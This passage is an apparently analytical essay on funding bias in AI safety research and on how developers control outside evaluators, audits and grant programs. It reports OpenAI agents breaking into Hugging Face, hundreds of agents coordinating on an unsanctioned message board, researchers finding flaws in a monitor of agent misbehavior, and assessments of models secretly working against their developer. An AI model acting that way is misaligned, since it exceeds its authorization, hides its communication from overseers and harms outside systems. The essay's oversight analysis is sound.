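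Holman and Bruner warn that independent funding can worsen the bias if the funder rewards productivity without checking whether it came from company money. Suppose a public agency pays for one more paper by anyone who wrote at least two in the first round. Only the survey researchers qualify, and the share of papers that find harm drops from 33% to 30%. If the agency instead ignores company-funded papers and supports everyone who wrote one without company funding, both groups qualify and the share rises to 36%. A broker that chose researchers by their publication record could worsen the bias in the same way as the agency's first rule.

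The simulation and the example show that selection alone can bias a field, not that it has biased social media research. The size of the effect depends on numbers that nobody has measured in that field.

### What medicine can add

Medicine has much more evidence on whether company funding is associated with favorable findings. Cochrane's *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a 2017 review by Lundh and colleagues, covers 75 papers that compared company-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with other studies.

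| Outcome | Risk ratio for sponsored studies | 95% interval | Papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| The product works | 1.27 | 1.17–1.37 | 25 |
| Favorable results on harms | 1.37 | 0.64–2.93 | 4 |
| Favorable overall conclusions | 1.34 | 1.19–1.51 | 29 |
| Conclusions agree with results | 0.83 | 0.70–0.98 | 6 |

If half of the other studies found that a product works, a ratio of 1.27 implies that about 64% of the sponsored ones did. Cochrane rates this evidence as moderate in quality, the evidence on conclusions as low and the evidence on harms as very low. The confidence interval for harms is so wide that sponsored studies could be more or less favorable than the others.

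The sponsored studies were at least as careful by the usual standards, and they were better at blinding, which means keeping people unaware of who gets which treatment. Cochrane concludes that standard checks for bias can't explain the difference in results. Companies may choose comparisons that favor their product, or researchers whose methods favor it. Some of the difference could also be innocent, since a company has little reason to pay for a trial of a drug it expects to fail.

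The fourth row shows that a company-funded paper can report its numbers correctly and still draw a more favorable conclusion than they support. This is a reason to read the results of any sponsored study before its summary.

### Whether the same thing could happen in AI research

Nobody seems to have counted industry ties in AI safety research as Bak-Coleman and colleagues did for social media research. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (2025) reports that large technology companies funded about 10% of papers at leading AI conferences. That figure covers all of AI and comes from a database's funding records, which probably miss funding that authors don't acknowledge. It is therefore more comparable to the 20% of social media articles with visible ties than to the 49%.

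*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) covers safety but sorts papers by employer. After controlling for topic, it estimates that a company paper has about a 9% chance of being among the most-cited 1%, compared with no more than 2% for an academic paper. It also finds surprisingly little co-authorship between companies and universities. Joint papers were the most common tie in social media research, so ties in AI safety may more often take the form of credits, fellowships and mentoring, which are harder to see and which counting company employees would also miss. *Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024* (2025) cites a study of 22 million articles from science generally, in which only 3.7% of authors with a single affiliation worked for a company.

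A proper count would cover a few hundred safety papers and include grants, credits, fellowships, joint papers and jobs from the previous five years. Anthropic and OpenAI could make this much easier by publishing the names of everyone they have given credits, with the date and topic of each award.

Until someone does the count, the selection model gives the best reason to expect a similar effect. The model requires researchers who use different methods, a field in which productive people gain influence, and a company that decides who gets extra resources. AI safety research has all three. A developer could bias the field without intending to, because a credit program limited to the developer's own priority topics already favors some researchers over others.

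However, AI researchers have alternatives that social media researchers mostly lack. Only Meta can change millions of people's Facebook feeds, but anyone can download an open-weight model or pay for access to a closed one. This narrows the gap in output between researchers with and without company support. If the company's money in the example above had increased output by 20% instead of doubling it, 57 researchers instead of 73 would have used surveys in the fourth round, and 36% of papers instead of 26% would have found harm.

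Researchers can't buy access to unreleased models, so developers' choice of who gets access should affect pre-release testing most. A handful of organizations do most of the published work in that area.

The bias might also be harder to measure in AI, because some alarming results suit a developer that warns about the technology, as Anthropic does. A more useful approach would be to count how many papers blame AI models in general and how many blame a particular company's decisions, and to compare researchers who have ties to that company with those who don't.

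## The Alignment Project, embedded evaluators and proposals for outside control

A developer can pay for research without favoring its own topics if it lets someone else choose the projects. OpenAI did this in February 2026 by giving money to a fund run by a British government body. Later that year, Anthropic and OpenAI opened some of their internal systems to outside evaluators and gave them some freedom to publish their findings.

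### OpenAI's grant to the Alignment Project

OpenAI announced a $7.5 million grant to the Alignment Project on February 19, according to Business Today (2026). The UK AI Security Institute set up the fund in 2025 to support research on preventing AI systems from acting against people's intentions. OpenAI writes in *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* that its money doesn't influence how the fund selects projects and only lets the fund support more of the proposals that experts have already vetted.

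The dates support OpenAI, because it joined too late to shape the list of topics or the pool of applicants. Applications closed on September 10, 2025, and the institute planned to announce its decisions by November 19.

OpenAI's grant of about £5.6 million is worth as much as 7,500 of its $1,000 research credits. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project*, the fund awarded over £27 million to more than 60 projects. At an average of roughly £450,000 each, OpenAI's grant pays for 12 projects.

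*The Alignment Project Application Guidance*, from the UK AI Security Institute, explains how the first round worked. Researchers submitted a short outline, which the institute judged on relevance, feasibility, originality, practical use and the team's ability to deliver. Shortlisted applicants then spent several weeks improving their proposals with a research sponsor, an expert from the institute. A panel that excluded the sponsors assessed the final versions, because a sponsor might favor a project she had helped write. A selection board made the decisions, according to the institute's *Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025).

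Developers could still take part. Anthropic and Amazon Web Services were among the original funders, and the guidance allowed each funder to "review and score applications according to their own criteria." A donor could read a detailed research plan before the work began, and its scores might affect whether the project was funded. Anthropic may never have used this right, but a researcher who wanted to expose a weakness in Claude would have had good reason to ask whether it had. The institute could have avoided the problem by keeping company donors out of the scoring.

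The rules are also vague about publication. Researchers report to the institute, typically in monthly calls, and submit a final report. When applicants asked whether they would need approval to publish, the institute replied that it would depend on the funding source and the type of project, and told them to check with the funder first. It seems to have been thinking mainly of venture capital, which the fund offers to companies. The institute gave this answer before OpenAI joined, so it doesn't show that OpenAI can read or delay anyone's paper. A simple rule that no donor may do either would have been better.

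OpenAI's money doesn't appear to come with special access to its models. The fund can offer cloud computing and API credits, which researchers could also buy themselves. OpenAI acknowledges that outsiders often struggle to do work that needs frontier models and a lot of computing power. It wants the fund to support more exploratory research, in fields such as game theory and cryptography, where it thinks the big developers often have no advantage.

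This is a sensible way to divide the work, but the projects OpenAI supports through the fund are unlikely to reveal much about the company. The fund mainly supports research on preventing AI systems from causing harm. It accepts governance work that fits these priorities, but a study of whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules would be an unusual choice, and the researcher would have no right to the company's records. OpenAI gave up control over admission and topics, but it still decides how deeply anyone can examine its models.

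### Six days at OpenAI

Outsiders learned much more about OpenAI itself from an investigation that the company negotiated with METR. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test of their hacking ability. Two METR employees and a researcher from another nonprofit then investigated how it had happened. They initially had two days on site, and OpenAI invited them back twice, for six days in total, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026).

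METR reported in August that about 1,200 agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on a board that OpenAI hadn't sanctioned, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. Three people working eight hours a day for six days have 144 hours between them. To read everything in that time, they would have needed to get through:

70,000 ÷ 144 ≈ 486 items an hour, or about eight a minute

They gave much of the analysis to AI agents instead. They warned in their report that these agents had much worse judgment than human researchers. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the investigators, later wrote that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or hard to understand.

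Mother Jones considers this study incomplete. It isn't a neutral critic, since its parent organization has sued OpenAI, but the investigators said the same about their own methods. Their findings are still valuable, since OpenAI is unlikely to have welcomed the report that hundreds of its agents had cooperated in an attack. The short visits probably limited what the investigators could find more than what they could say.

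In a longer visit with a narrower focus, a METR employee and a Redwood Research employee spent three weeks trying to defeat the system that OpenAI uses to detect misbehavior by its own agents. METR reported in October that they had found several new vulnerabilities.

### METR inside Anthropic

An embedded evaluator works inside a developer with continuing access to its models and staff, instead of visiting after something has gone wrong. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to embedding evaluators in September 2026. He wanted them to check whether it followed its safety practices, report incidents and examine models during training, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. OpenAI's Sam Altman also promised to embed evaluators, with "employee-like access."

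The negotiations were difficult. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, which carries a Reuters report, says both companies sought significant control over what evaluators could publish because they feared exposing trade secrets. A person familiar with the talks said Anthropic later became more flexible.

On October 15, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that the company had started to give a METR team this access. The six members have company computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Employees can talk to them as they would to a colleague working on the same risks, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026). Customer data, legally privileged information and details of the models' architecture are off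 limits.

Anthropic can't veto METR's reports, but it can require METR to remove information in narrow categories that the two agreed on beforehand. METR may then tell readers whether it thinks the cuts were justified, as long as it doesn't reveal what it removed. This solves much of the problem with OpenAI's contracts for pre-release testers, because a tester who disagrees with the company can say so in public.

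Anthropic doesn't give every evaluator these rights. It has three tiers:

- Evaluators in the lowest tier do a narrow review and need approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report on these terms.
- Those in the middle tier get more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions that they may dispute.
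- METR is alone in the top tier, which adds access similar to an employee's.

Anthropic says evaluators need expertise, independence, enough access and freedom to publish, but SecureBio's terms don't meet the last condition. Anthropic has a better reason for caution here than with most topics, since careless writing about biological weapons could help someone build one. It says it will consider giving SecureBio more access and publication rights after the review.

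Anthropic chose METR but doesn't pay it. METR lives on donations, and it refuses any that employees of frontier AI companies make or direct.

METR has since published reviews of two sections of Anthropic's August risk report, one on misaligned models in high-stakes settings and one on the automation of AI research. It had already reviewed several of Anthropic's risk reports without employee-like access, so it's hard to tell how much the new arrangement contributed.

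### OpenAI's four assessors

OpenAI took longer and offered less. In October it fired three employees, saying they had violated its policies on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they were fired because of how they communicated with outside evaluators, according to *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), a CNBC article reprinted by Formosa Deportiva. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were now afraid to speak. OpenAI disputed his account, and outsiders can't easily tell who is right.

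On November 16, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that its first embedded assessors are Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. OpenAI says that, depending on what each assessment needs, they can see some of the resources its own researchers use, including checkpoints, source code, training data and monitoring systems.

The four have different jobs. Apollo has six people and four months to examine whether models could secretly work against OpenAI and whether its safeguards would detect it. METR will assess alignment and monitoring, with a focus on OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of the tests OpenAI uses to detect deception and similar behavior.

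Goodfire will study the inner workings of models during training and help OpenAI debug them. It will publish some of this work, but the work is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. This is probably useful, but it's closer to consulting than to oversight, and an assessor that helps repair a model has a reason to judge the repair favorably.

Apollo's terms are the easiest to compare with METR's at Anthropic. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by the blogger Zvi, quotes Apollo's announcement. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but may not ask for removals simply because a finding is unfavorable. Apollo can explain how the removals affect its conclusions.

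A stricter rule applies to information from staff. Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that a monitoring system failed for two weeks in June. Apollo can't publish this unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, perhaps from the system's records. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo may report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions, so readers would know that something was missing but not what it was.

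OpenAI also decides which employees the assessors can talk to freely. If anyone else approaches Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before a substantive conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). After the dismissals in October, an employee with a serious concern might well stay silent rather than let the company know she wants to talk. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, says conversations with staff help evaluators find their blind spots. She also objects that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages.

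OpenAI replied that there are no standards yet for embedded evaluations, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Zvi credits the company with choosing good evaluators when nobody had forced it to, but concludes that it hasn't kept Altman's promise of employee-like access. That seems right, since an employee can normally talk to her colleagues without asking who is on a list.

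| Decision | Alignment Project | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Admission | The UK institute's selection board; funders may score | Anthropic chose METR | OpenAI chose Apollo |
| Topic | The institute's priorities | Risks, incidents and safety practices | Four claims about models working against OpenAI |
| Depth of access | Cloud computing and API credits | Close to an employee's, with three exclusions | What OpenAI agrees to provide |
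| Logs | With whoever runs the model | Presumably on Anthropic's systems | Presumably on OpenAI's systems |
| Publication | Depends on the funder | No veto; narrow redactions that METR can dispute | Redactions; OpenAI must confirm what staff say unless Apollo can establish it |
| Money | Governments, companies and philanthropists | METR takes none from AI companies | OpenAI generally offers to pay assessors |
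| Termination | The funders | Presumably Anthropic | Four-month pilot |

The Alignment Project took the choice of researchers and topics away from OpenAI but did not let anyone examine the company more closely. Embedded evaluators can examine developers much more closely, and METR has strong publication rights at Anthropic, but the developers still choose the evaluators.

### A safe harbor for independent researchers

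Most researchers will never work inside Anthropic. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, by Shayne Longpre and colleagues (2024), addresses a more common problem they face, that a company could close their accounts or even sue them for testing a public model's safeguards.

The paper asks companies for a legal commitment not to sue researchers who act in good faith and follow the rules for disclosing security flaws, and for a technical commitment to protect those researchers from losing their accounts.

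A company can't always tell from a list of prompts whether a researcher is acting in good faith, so independent review matters. Suppose a student sends 2,000 jailbreak prompts and the company's software suspends her account. The proposal would let universities vouch for researchers in advance, and it would also let her appeal to an independent reviewer, who would compare the prompts with her research plan and ask whether she had kept the dangerous answers private. If she had acted responsibly, she would get her account back.

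Under the safe harbor, the developer would no longer decide alone who gets access and who loses it, but it could still set prices, keep logs and choose which models to offer. It would lose little, since the research covers products that anyone can buy. The safe harbor wouldn't let outsiders find out how a company trained its next model, or whether agents inside the company had misbehaved.

### Audits of the developer

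*Frontier AI Auditing*, by Miles Brundage and colleagues (2026), proposes that outside auditors verify developers' claims about safety and security and compare the developers' practices with relevant standards. Auditors would have deep but secure access to information that the public can't see.

One of the four claims that Apollo will assess is that no model has tried to work against the company during internal use. Someone with an ordinary account can't check this. An auditor could read the monitoring records, interview the people who run the monitoring system and plant a few fake incidents to see whether the system catches them. She would also need to find out whether the company had shown her all the records.

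The paper describes four levels of assurance, from an audit of one system over a limited period to continuous checks that should work even if the company tries to deceive the auditor. The higher the level, the less readers have to trust the company to accept a conclusion. OpenAI's pilots seem closer to the bottom of this scale, because OpenAI selects much of the evidence and most of the witnesses. METR's team at Anthropic has a better chance of noticing that something is missing, since its members can talk to staff much more freely.

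An audit can still go wrong if the developer chooses the auditor, because a company that dislikes this year's report can hire a more lenient auditor next year. Anthropic compares its approach to bank supervision, in which regulators place examiners inside the largest banks, but banks can't choose or dismiss their examiners. The White House accord that Anthropic and OpenAI signed in September doesn't solve this problem, because it is voluntary and only commits companies to work with an independent auditor or evaluator.

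### The developers' case for control

Security is the developers' best argument for controlling access themselves, because outsiders might leak trade secrets or dangerous details. But some of the information a company most wants to protect is also relevant to how dangerous its models are, so it can't hide everything sensitive from evaluators.

Anthropic's agreement with METR is good evidence that a developer can manage this risk without a veto. METR works on Anthropic's computers, can't see the most sensitive categories of information and has to accept narrow redactions. If these precautions are enough for six people with nearly as much access as an employee, it's hard to see why a company needs to approve the conclusions of someone with much less. Anthropic could answer that it trusts METR after working with it for over a year. This is a fair reason to vet people carefully, but a broker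 could do the vetting too.

Developers can also argue that they act faster than a committee. A model may be only weeks from release, and the Alignment Project planned to make decisions eight to ten weeks after its deadline. Some awards took longer, since OpenAI's grant in February was still paying for projects in the same round. But companies aren't always quick. Anthropic announced METR's access 33 days after Amodei's essay, and OpenAI took 65 days to announce its four assessors. For pre-release tests, a broker would have to approve a group of evaluators and agree on their contracts in advance, so they could start as soon as a model was ready.

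Developers' expertise is a stronger reason to involve them than to put them in charge. Their staff know which tests are feasible and which results are probably errors. The Alignment Project solves a similar problem by having its research sponsors help improve a proposal and then leave the decision to others. A developer's engineers could advise outside researchers in the same way.

Finally, the developer gets the blame when its model does harm. California sued OpenAI in November over the Hugging Face attack and other incidents that the state's attorney general described as showing a "loss of control." A university that had approved a dangerous test would probably share the criticism with the developer. The risk of blame justifies safety rules and an emergency stop, but not control over the report, since what the tester later writes doesn't change the harm a runaway agent does.

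### What can go wrong with a broker

A broker may depend on the companies as much as the researchers do. OpenAI provided about a fifth of the Alignment Project's money, and Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services also fund it. The institute also tests these developers' models and relies on them for early access. It might hesitate to fund a project that would anger them, even if no donor complained. METR has avoided company money, but its work would be much harder if developers withdrew their free tokens and refused it access.

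Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told CNBC that the problem, "as always, is money," and asked who would pay evaluators to do this work. Philanthropists can support a few small nonprofits, but they can lose interest. Developers could pay into a common pool under a long contract, which would make it harder for them to punish the broker for one unfavorable report. A compulsory fee would be safer still, but it would require a law.

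There are also very few people who can do the work. METR lists 27 technical staff, and sending six people to each of the nine companies that the Future of Life Institute grades would take 54, twice as many as it has. A broker could recruit from the developers, as the UK institute has done from OpenAI and Google DeepMind, but it would have to watch for recruits who are still loyal to their former employers or hope to go back. OpenAI's protocols for its assessors include conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods, which should help with both.

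A broker with less knowledge than the UK institute might approve a test that lets an agent reach the internet, or reject a good project because its reviewers didn't understand it. It might also accept incomplete data, as Social Science One did from Facebook. A broker with no specialists on staff will tend to ask the developer for technical advice, which could give the developer back much of the influence it had given up.

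Even a good broker may not keep its program running. The Alignment Project is now closed to applications, and the institute says it is unlikely to run a similar program in 2026, though it expects to offer other academic grants. The developers' own programs will probably still be open to a student who needs help with a project this year.
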